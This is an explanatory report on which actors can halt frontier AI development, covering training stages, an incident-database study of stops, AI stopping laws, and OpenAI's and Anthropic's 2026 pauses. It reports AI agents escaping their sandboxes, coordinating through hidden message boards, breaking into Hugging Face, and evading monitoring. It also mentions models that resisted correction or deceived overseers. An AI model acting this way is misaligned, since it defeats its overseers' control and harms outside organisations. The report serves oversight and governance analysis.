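# Who Can Stop Frontier AI Development: Labs, Governments, Enterprises, Civil Society and Investors

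## What does it mean to stop frontier AI development?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A small number of companies train these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and people in the field call these companies labs. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines the term more narrowly, as highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The definition says "could" because dangerous abilities can appear without warning, and the paper calls for rules that apply before anyone knows whether a particular model has them.

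Labs use safeguards to prevent misuse, theft, and behaviour the developer did not intend. If these prove inadequate, someone may have to halt training or take a model offline. In 2026, two models went offline in one evening under a US government order, and OpenAI halted parts of its own training more than once. A stop ends an activity until someone permits it again. A pause is a stop with an intended end, while a slowdown lets the activity continue at a slower pace.

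### The stages of development

A model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which set the strength of the connections in a neural network. Labs produce the weights in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes.

Most of the work of training a model happens in pretraining, when the lab feeds it billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but isn't trained for a particular task. A lab can stop a pretraining run or choose not to start one. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment (how reliably a model acts as its developers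 intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage.

Post-training then refines the base model. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Smaller training runs continued.

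Labs usually give a model to their own staff before releasing it to the public, a step called internal deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats this as a separate stage between research and external deployment. A model in internal use can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on that document. A lab stops internal deployment by taking away its staff's access to the model. OpenAI did this with a model it had trained for long tasks, after the model failed in ways that existing tests had missed, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

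Release is the last stage, when a lab can withhold a finished model, offer it only to selected customers, or withdraw it later. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on Anthropic's pauses, reports that Amodei said on X that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026.

The effect of a stop depends on when it comes. If a lab never begins pretraining, there is no new model for anyone to steal or misuse. If it halts reinforcement learning, the partly trained weights remain on its servers. If it only withholds release, its staff may keep using the model every day, including to build the next one.

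### What outsiders can see

Release is the easiest stage to watch from outside. Anyone with an account can test a released model, and labs publish system cards, which report how a model performed in tests of ability and safety. But a decision to hold a model back can stay private, and Amodei's post about Mythos came some months after the hold had ended.

Outsiders can see much less during internal deployment. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that labs increasingly use their strongest models to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that labs' internal decisions determine which products exist later, and that regulators face a circular problem because they need information "that only oversight could compel". For example, a regulator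 can hardly demand test results for a model it does not know exists.

Training is even harder to observe. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date of the training run it delayed by six weeks, or will see the run begin. That seems right, though the same commentary concedes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Outsiders therefore have some reason to believe that a delay took place, but they cannot check how long it was.

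Outsiders who gain access to the training process do so by agreement with the lab. In November 2026 OpenAI signed up four organisations whose staff would work inside the lab as outside testers, known as embedded evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what they may receive, depending on the evaluation: model checkpoints (saved copies from partway through training), source code, training data and records from monitoring systems. OpenAI's chief executive had promised access like an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the evaluators had very narrow scopes and that none could read the company's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

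Even people with full access to an AI system may not understand what it is doing. Between May and July 2026, agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped the restrictions on OpenAI's internal tests and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood it only after an audit in July.

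Training is conspicuous in one respect, because pretraining needs an enormous amount of compute, meaning the chips and data centres on which models run. Some labs rent this compute from other companies. Somebody who tracks chips could therefore guess that a large run is possible, but not what it is for. This clue is getting weaker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, and less from larger pretraining runs.

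### Why some models cannot be withdrawn

Most frontier models from the big American labs are hosted, meaning the weights stay on servers the lab controls and customers send requests over the internet. The lab withdraws such a model by no longer answering requests. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) notes that OpenAI's public service already has systems for taking models down.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can download, run, alter and share them. Even if the developer deletes its own copy and publishes no successor, the other copies keep working, so any decision or order to stop has to come before publication to be effective. Rosenbacke and colleagues remark that after publication there is also no longer a company in which to place a supervisor. Theft of a hosted model's weights would have much the same result, which is why a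 lab might delay training to improve its security.

A hosted model's abilities can also spread through distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that a student can acquire a teacher's abilities without its safeguards, especially if an attacker extracts the teacher's step-by-step reasoning. In the company's own tests, attacks aimed at that reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with newer ones. The newer safeguards don't affect material that someone collected earlier, so some of a hosted model's abilities may remain available in other models after it is withdrawn.

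### One model, one company or the whole field

Stopping one model doesn't necessarily stop a company's other AI work, because the company still has its staff, chips and other models. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model but still released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

Stopping a whole company would mean halting every frontier training run, and possibly internal use as well, since staff could otherwise continue the research with the models they already have. None of OpenAI's or Anthropic's pauses went this far. A company that did stop entirely would leave its rivals free to continue. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes from his announcement, Amodei says that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If that is right, a long stop at one lab would mostly change which lab is ahead.

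To stop the whole field, every organisation able to train a frontier model, in every country, would have to halt, and each would want some assurance that the others had done so. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary changes of pace were a good first step but that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) favours a slower pace but calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build it first, that the benefits are great and that safe development is possible. People who disagree about "stopping AI" are often talking about different targets, and a government's ability to remove one model in an evening is weak evidence about whether anyone could halt the field.

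### Who might do it

This report considers five kinds of actor. Labs know the most about their own models and can halt them directly. Governments can give labs binding orders, within their borders and legal powers. Enterprises are the companies that buy, host or supply frontier AI, including customers, cloud providers and chip makers, and they can refuse to deal with a lab. Civil society, which covers outside evaluators, campaigners, academics and journalists, can investigate, publish and go to court. Investors can withhold money or use their votes as shareholders.

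*Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, distinguishes the levers an actor holds from the pathways by which it can influence somebody else's use of a lever. For example, a campaigner who persuades a minister to act is influencing the use of a lever that the minister holds.

The categories also overlap. Google owns a lab, sells cloud computing, designs its own AI chips and has invested in Anthropic. Microsoft trains its own models, hosts OpenAI's and owns a stake in OpenAI. A cloud provider that cut off a lab might therefore reduce the value of its own investment.

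### What counts as control

Rosenbacke and colleagues offer the most useful definition of control for this purpose. The ability to warn, audit or recommend is not enough for them. Control requires identifiable people and institutions that can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt the action while doing so can still change the outcome. Those people must also answer for failing to act. This is a demanding definition, and the last condition is debatable, since an official with an effective off switch and no fear of punishment could still use it. It does explain why switches go unused, though. (Three of the paper's four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, which they disclose.)

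The paper also distinguishes technical control, the ability to monitor, constrain or stop a system, from institutional control, which means that particular people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide on a stop. OpenAI's experience illustrates the difference. On 20 September 2026 an agent in training found a gap in its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the company halted the job only after two and a half hours, 日本時事新聞 reports. In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system that cuts off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. Someone or something must first decide to give that order, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes.

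Four yardsticks follow fairly directly from the definition:

- **Visibility** is what an actor can learn about a model and its safeguards, and how early.
- **Authority** is the power to give an order that a lab must obey, as distinct from the power to warn, publish or persuade.
- **Speed** is the time from the first evidence of a problem to an effective stop. For the Hugging Face incident that clock starts in May, when engineers saw the first signs.
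- **Incentives** are what an actor gains or loses by stopping a model. OpenAI estimated in its August account that its new monitoring alone consumed computing equal to roughly 20% of the model use it covered, before counting the cost of delayed research.

An actor can do well on one of these criteria and badly on the rest. A lab knows the most about its own models but often has the strongest commercial reason to continue. An evaluator may have fewer reasons to ignore problems but no power to order a lab to stop.

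Actors often prefer threatening a stop to carrying one out, but the lab must believe that the actor is able to act and would accept the consequences. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw on the theory of regulation to argue that a warning has little force if its recipients know that no order will follow. Their example is the Swiss financial regulator, which had broad powers and voiced concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest measure before the bank collapsed in 2023. A lab's promises to stop itself also need to be credible. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, Anthropic once pledged to pause under certain conditions but retreated from the pledge in February 2026, arguing that the world would be less safe if one lab stopped while its rivals raced on. Amodei still says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe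 that safe development was impossible, but Anthropic itself would make that judgment.

Rosenbacke and colleagues, who later propose outside supervisors with power to halt a lab's work, ask for four things to show outsiders that a power to stop is real: a named person who owns the decision, a date when the arrangement took effect, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. If no stop has yet happened, they accept an admission of that instead. OpenAI's public account meets this standard only in part. It gives dates, and the September halt was a real stop. But the oversight it describes rests with an internal advisory group and a board committee rather than a named person, and CIOL found no published figures on how often Control Room has ended a job. A high figure would be hard to interpret, since frequent stops can mean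 vigilant supervision or poor control earlier on. Rosenbacke and colleagues would rather know how many decisions changed after someone objected, before a stop became necessary.

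## How often are harmful AI systems stopped, and by whom?

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), by a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, examines about 1,400 reported cases of AI harm and finds that nothing had stopped the system in about four out of five. It is the nearest thing to a systematic count, since most arguments about who can stop AI rest on a handful of well-known episodes.

### How Perez counted

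The cases come from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near harms involving AI. A nonprofit maintains it, largely from news reports. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop the coding rules and coded the other 1,400. In 187 of those, the AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded each incident from the same reports without seeing each other's answers. They recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and then chose one of four answers on whether a stop had been feasible: a means of stopping it existed and somebody used it, a means existed and nobody used it, no means existed but one was possible, or no stop was possible even in principle.

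When the models disagreed, Perez either decided the case personally or applied a set of rules, the last of which settled any remaining doubt against the article's thesis. Perez deposited these rules in a public registry before applying them to the full set, but after both models had finished coding and after looking at their disagreements on 200 incidents. This is weaker than fixing everything before any data came in, but much better than choosing the rules once the totals were known.

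The study defines "stop" narrowly. In 2016 a security robot ran over a small child in a shopping mall and then resumed its patrol, and the mall docked its robots within days. Perez does not count this as a stop because the harm was already done. But the study does count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, which came after one of its cars had killed a pedestrian, and it's hard to see how the two cases differ.

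### Who did the stopping

Perez found no stop in 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or 80.1%. The other 241 divide as follows:

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 | 32% |
| An order from a government agency | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting the system off | 34 | 14% |
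| An automatic cut-off inside the system | 32 | 13% |

In a typical private decision, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016, within a day of its first racist posts. Agency orders include the 2019 grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, after flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes. Agencies and courts together account for 99 stops, about 8% of all incidents. Automatic kill switches are the least common way of stopping a system.

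Campaigners, journalists and investors don't appear in the table, partly because the categories show who carried out a stop, and Perez did not separately score who prompted it. If a newspaper story led a company to withdraw a product, Perez counts the stop as the company's. Someone also had to bring the private-law claims behind 13 of the 41 court orders, such as the 2020 Italian ruling that Deliveroo's system for ranking its riders discriminated unlawfully.

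Stops were more common for more autonomous systems. They occurred in 18% of incidents with ordinary tools, 23% with systems that assist a human decision, and 32% with what Perez calls agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision. This definition includes self-driving cars and patrolling robots as well as software agents. The pattern held after Perez accounted for the type of harm, but Perez doesn't claim to know the cause. One possible cause is that self-driving cars often need permits, which a regulator can suspend, as California did with the company Pony.ai in 2021.

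### What was missing when nothing stopped the system

A stop was possible in principle in all 1,213 incidents, but 972 had none. In 340 of those, somebody had a usable means of stopping the system and didn't use it. The other 632 lacked something needed for a stop, which Perez classes as legal or institutional authority in 506 cases and technology in 126.

COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending, is Perez's example of a legal gap. Critics documented its errors and racial skew, and defendants challenged it in court, but no institution had the job of suspending it. A legal gap means that nobody could make the operator switch off its system, even if the operator was able to do so. This is the normal situation for a hosted frontier model, since the lab can always stop answering requests. The two models often gave different answers about whether a stop in such cases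 had been available or merely possible, differing on 273 of the 972.

The four-to-one ratio of legal to technical gaps is the least robust of the main results. The coding rules count deepfakes and other AI-generated content on platforms as legal gaps, on the ground that the main thing missing is a duty to remove such content. Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 cases, Codex in 322, and both in 249. Perez tested the rule's effect by reversing the 78 cases that it had settled after a disagreement, which lowers the legal share from 80% to between 68% and 77%. That test excludes the cases where the models agreed from the start. Under the extreme assumption that all 249 cases in which both cited the rule are technical gaps, the legal share would fall to 41%. The ratio therefore depends on how the rule defines a legal gap, and Perez acknowledges that a reader who gives more weight to the difficulty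 of screening such content in advance would call many of these gaps technical.

The missing element varied by type. It was legal in 92% of economic harms, 90% of societal harms and 83% of informational harms, but only 20% of physical ones. For agentic systems the legal share was 14%, and most cases lacked a working technical means of stopping the system. This result is the closest to current worries about frontier AI, but it rests on only 35 incidents. Of the 30 with a technical gap, 15 involved vehicles, eight robots and six software agents. Perez labels the breakdown exploratory because it was not part of the registered plan.

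Cases of a system resisting a stop are even rarer. Perez found two: a Cruise robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and the Grok chatbot, which in 2025 kept bringing up the same political topic in unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

The two models' labels for what had stopped the system matched in 80% of incidents, and their labels for feasibility matched in only 60%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.46 for what had stopped the system and 0.32 for feasibility. Kappa tends to look low when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. There is no agreement figure for the split between legal and technical gaps, which exists only in the final coding.

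As a check, Perez looked separately at the 677 incidents that Claude and Codex had coded identically and found no stop in 82.6% of them. The models' agreement supports this result only to the extent that they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one dataset and 60% on another, and that more accurate models shared more errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten models acting as judges provided only as much evidence as about 3.5 independent judges, and using models from different families did not remove the problem. Perez also found shared errors when rereading 24 of the harder and higher-stakes incidents on which Claude and Codex had agreed, and changed the coding in five.

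Even so, only very large coding errors, heavily skewed in one direction, would overturn the finding that most of these harms were not stopped. Resolving the contested cases in the opposite direction raises the share not stopped to about 86%.

The bigger difficulty is that the database is an incomplete sample. Daniel Atherton, one of its editors, told Time that journalists cover only a subset of real incidents and that not all of that coverage reaches the database. Its contents also depend on where the editors look. In spring 2026, they were searching Balkan and other Southeastern European news intensively for incidents they had missed, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026). Perez concedes that a catalogue of things that went wrong will almost inevitably show few stops, because a stop that prevents harm seldom makes the news. Reports may also omit what a company did after an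 incident. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), an earlier study of the same database, analysed every incident tagged with an official response from the developer or operator, of which there were only 48.

Almost none of the recorded cases involve frontier training. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a language model to classify incidents in the same database, places only 2% of them before deployment and attributes 57% of the risks reported in 2025 to malicious actors. Stops inside labs can also stay secret for months. Perez notes that Anthropic rolled back some training of its Mythos Preview model in February 2026 but disclosed this only in August. The May snapshot also predates the US government's June order and OpenAI's July disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in.

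The 80% figure is therefore a fair estimate of how often publicly reported harms from AI products continue without interruption, but it is weak evidence about the chance that somebody would halt a dangerous training run. That chance could be higher than 20%, because there are few frontier labs and governments watch them closely, or lower, because outsiders see little of the training.

### The four dimensions of a stop

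Perez's explanation for the low rate is that a switch is only one part of a stop. The article separates four dimensions:

- **Technical affordances** are the forms of interruption that are physically possible, including how fast they work and what damage they might do.
- **Interruption authority** is who may stop what, and against whose objection.
- **Epistemic triggers** are the evidence that suffices to justify a stop.
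- **Epistemic standing** is whose knowledge counts in starting, confirming or contesting one.

An escalator scores well on all four criteria: the stop button works at once, anyone may press it, the danger is visible, and recognising it takes no expertise. But in February 2026, a man fell and became trapped on an escalator at a station near Boston, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without anyone pressing the button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons, and when a woman was trapped on the same escalator in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. The campaign may have helped, though two incidents prove little.

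Each dimension is harder with an AI agent. The developer, the company using the agent and the owner of the servers can each stop only part of the system. The firm usually judges for itself whether the evidence justifies a stop, and a capable system might tamper with that evidence. This scheme does not treat incentives as a separate dimension, although they may matter a great deal in the 340 incidents where a usable stop went unused.

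### What forty laws and frameworks require

Perez then looked for stopping rules in forty instruments of AI governance, including laws, technical standards and companies' own safety frameworks. Seven contain binding provisions that interrupt a system or a service:

| Instrument | What it requires or permits |
| --- | --- |
| EU AI Act (2024) | High-risk systems must have a stop function; users must suspend them on signs of risk; authorities can order withdrawal or recall |
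| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Developers, providers and users must activate an emergency shutdown at a central agency's request, to prevent imminent harm to life or body, unless they have good cause to refuse |
| South Korea, Framework Act on AI (2026) | The science minister can order a company to cease or correct a breach of its safety duties |
| Vietnam, Law on AI (2025) | Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident; state agencies can require suspension or recall |
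| China, Generative AI Interim Measures (2023) | Providers must stop generating and transmitting illegal content; regulators can suspend the service |
| China, Human-like Interactive AI Measures (2026) | Providers must limit or stop a service on finding a major security threat; regulators can order a stop if a provider refuses to make corrections |
| California, AI Transparency Act (2024) | A provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the labelling of AI output |

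The figure of seven out of forty sounds worse than it is because thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots that address much the same problem, and several others are voluntary documents. On the other hand, California's entry is really a labelling rule.

The survey also covers only instruments written for AI, but a government without an AI stopping law may still be able to stop an AI system. The agencies in Perez's incident data often relied on older powers, such as aviation law and driving permits, and the June order against Anthropic was an export control. Perez objects that lawmakers designed these powers for other technologies, and that AI governance has no counterpart to the procedure aviation follows after a grounding, from investigation and repair to a conditional return to service. After American regulators grounded the 737 MAX, for example, they specified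 the corrections each aircraft needed before it could fly again. None of the forty instruments settles who may authorise an AI system's return to service, or on what evidence.

### The proposed reform

Perez proposes two layers of law, the first of which is meant to make stops possible. Every party that controls a point where an agent can be halted would have to maintain the means to halt it and use them when ordered. There are six such points: the model, its connections to outside tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips and the power supply. A public agency would gain emergency power over cloud providers, model hosts and similar infrastructure. It would give reasons for its orders and set conditions for resuming. Orders would expire unless renewed, and those affected would get a prompt review. Regulators and outside evaluators would have an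 enforceable right to see the evidence.

The second layer is for cases in which a stop fails. Physical equipment under an agent's control would need a manual switch that anyone present could use. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to keep a minimum service going without the AI. Some actions, such as large money transfers, would take effect only after a delay, and copies of essential records would be kept where the agent could not reach them.

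The incident study supports some parts of this better than others. The duty to maintain a means of stopping follows from the technical gaps among agentic systems, though that group includes only six software agents. The 34 stops by platforms and cloud providers show that infrastructure companies can cut a system off, but not how well they would do it under an emergency order. The incident data don't support the right to see evidence, because Perez did not code what anyone knew at the time. That right rests on the argument that developers control the tests of their own models, and on experiments in which models deceived their overseers. Perez cites the 80% of incidents without a stop to support the second layer, but in most of those nobody tried to stop anything, so they were not failed attempts.

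A catalogue of harms also contains no false alarms, so it cannot show how readily an agency should use an emergency power. Perez's best evidence on that question comes from oil drilling. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, the US government halted all deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order as too broad, but the government issued another with the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

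## Can a lab halt its own training?

Almost none of the incidents in Perez's study took place during frontier training. The best evidence about frontier training comes from OpenAI, which halted parts of its own training twice between July and October 2026. A lab evidently can halt itself, but it is less clear whether it will do so in time, since OpenAI's first halt came nearly eight weeks after staff saw agents using the internet without permission.

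### What OpenAI knew before the break-in

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a technical report published with it describe what went wrong when agents were working on training tasks and on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and use security flaws. OpenAI meant most of the agents to work alone, each in a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer). In May, some of them began leaving messages for one another in an internal service that supplies software packages, and by 26 May they had reached the internet through it.

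On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity in the research network. Internal responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package service to leave each other messages and to reach other parts of the network. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

On 4 July the agents put so much load on the service that it crashed. The security team then found that an intruder had administrator-level control of the service, took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and built a replacement. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and by the end of 8 July the agents were back on the internet with a new message board. OpenAI had in effect stopped and restarted without understanding the problem. The leaders of the July response did not realise that the earlier message board existed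 or why it mattered, although colleagues had seen it in May and June.

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, replaced stolen credentials and publicly disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI started stopping the tests after an alert about its internal systems. On 20 July, after the two companies compared stolen credentials, OpenAI found out that its own agents were probably the intruders.

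This is a poor result, given that OpenAI had the best access to the evidence. It had the records, but nobody connected the signs from May, June and July. It also had automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting), but had not switched them on for these tests.

OpenAI has since replayed the recorded activity through an expanded version of that monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That's encouraging, but the replay may have been easier than a new case, because OpenAI had already used hindsight from the incident to improve its monitors. A model's written reasoning can also misrepresent its aims. OpenAI's chief scientist,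 Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that risk in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) and said the company designs its training to keep models from learning to lie in that reasoning.

### The two halts

The table compares the two halts. Information on the first comes from OpenAI's August announcement. Information on the second comes from OpenAI's September report, as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

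| | July halt | September halt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence | The Hugging Face break-in; from 7 August, signs that an unreleased model called Astra might have critical hacking abilities | An agent reached the internet from a training run that should have had no access |
| What stopped | Frontier models in research that ran code or used online tools; reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run, for longer | The affected run, permanently; then all other training, testing and tool use with the most capable models |
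| What continued | Smaller training runs, and work that met the new security rules | Work on less capable models |
| Conditions for restart | Better isolation and monitoring for each type of work; for the largest run, more evidence of alignment | Confirmation of a working fix, and more attempts to break through the defences |

OpenAI announced both decisions in the company's name. The *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's safety policy at the time, gave the company's leadership the final decision on safeguards. On-call responders, who are lower in the hierarchy, can interrupt a single run. After the July incident, OpenAI promised clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve its restart, which suggests the old rules were unclear.

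OpenAI took ten days, from 20 to 29 July, to shut down the model that drove the break-in and others in its family. It began by blocking the ExploitGym tests on 20 July. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work with that family of models, and on 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down one more copy from the same family, which had seen little use.

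The public learned on 18 August of OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning. The announcement describes the pause in the past tense, and Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, dates it to late July, although ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported it as upcoming. The pause was probably over before anyone outside the company could comment on it.

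OpenAI cited its Astra model as a second reason for the slowdown. It delayed the model's release on 7 August and voluntarily told the US government, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra had no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but a different model from the same family used material left behind by other agents to regain control of an internal OpenAI service on 19 July.

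### Why OpenAI had to stop again

The second escape came about a month after OpenAI announced its new defences. The network restrictions were insufficient, but the monitoring worked, so Kahn's conclusion that the defences were insufficient is only partly right. In its safety case for the training run (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the run was safe enough to go ahead), OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch it if it did. The agent did reach the internet, and monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes.

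OpenAI's August rules told responders to pause a run if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. In September they took about two and a half hours to pause a run, about five times as long as the rule allowed if the alert was top priority, as an escape to the internet presumably would be. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and this left people confused about whether it was supposed to stop at all.

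Sources disagree about when this halt began. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI counts 11 days up to the restart on 1 October, which puts the start on 20 September. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* places the decision on 25 September. OpenAI said it stopped the affected run and "subsequently" decided to pause the rest, which explains most of the difference. So the affected run stopped on 20 September, and the wider pause began within five days and lasted between six and eleven days.

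Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of its own agents attack the defences. They found previously unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes that let them leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these and resumed. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors. That is a fairly weak standard, since the agents in July had used methods that were far from trivial.

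Outsiders heard about the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. A day earlier, METR, which evaluates frontier models, and the safety group Redwood Research had published the results of a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the reviewers had found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, so OpenAI restarted on its own assurance. The review took place earlier in the year, so it doesn't show that the October defences were bad.

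### The 35-second switch and the safety review

Control Room, OpenAI's 35-second cut-off, addresses part of what went wrong in July and September. It sits in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research team building a stop into its own job. 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that if Control Room fails, the output of frontier research jobs also stops. Disabling Control Room to keep one of these jobs running would therefore halt the job.

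The system now alerts the security team and automatically pauses the run when monitors detect that a model has reached the live internet. The automatic pause matters more than the 35 seconds, because the long delay in September came before anyone gave an order. But an automatic pause was also the plan in September, so its reliability needs watching.

OpenAI's standards for safety cases are still loose. In guidelines published on 29 September, it called such cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model by staff or customers. In November OpenAI also required a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release.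 Its internal advisory group "may" review the resulting decisions, so that step appears to be optional.

### What Anthropic has held back

Anthropic's first restraint of 2026 was a limit on release. It restricted access to Mythos in April, during the February-to-June hold that Amodei later described. When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic maintained that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that would warrant a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

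After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of its own tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that it found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had reached the internet from an outside company's test environment and entered real organisations' systems without authorisation. The safeguards had failed to prevent this misbehaviour, although the models had not escaped as OpenAI's had, because they already had internet access, by design or by mistake.

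By the end of November, Anthropic had slowed down too. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei described the six-week delay in pretraining as a precaution rather than a response to a security incident, and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. The company will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei presents this wait as an experiment and a small first step against full recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. The wait doesn't cover other uses of the new model, and Lotz mentions no test that the model must pass before the wait ends.

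In the same essay, Amodei proposes that the law require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and some control over the pace of frontier development. The 14-day wait is a modest version of the speed limit, and the training delay is a modest version of the control over pace. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators.

Under the voluntary version, Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier, how long to wait and when to drop the rule. A law would take those decisions away from it and bind its competitors as well. Amodei says Anthropic hopes to formalise the voluntary steps over time, so he doesn't claim they are a substitute for a law. He also wants any federal law to set a minimum that American states could exceed.

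### When a safety framework requires a stop

In principle, neither lab should need to improvise, because a safety framework sets levels of dangerous ability in advance and specifies the safeguards a model needs at each one. If a model reaches a level before the safeguards are ready, the lab is supposed to hold it back.

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* has two main capability levels. OpenAI may not release a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the Critical level, OpenAI also needs adequate safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. Only the Critical level can therefore delay training. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, assesses the evidence and recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees those decisions. No outsider decides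 whether a model has reached a level or how small the risk must be.

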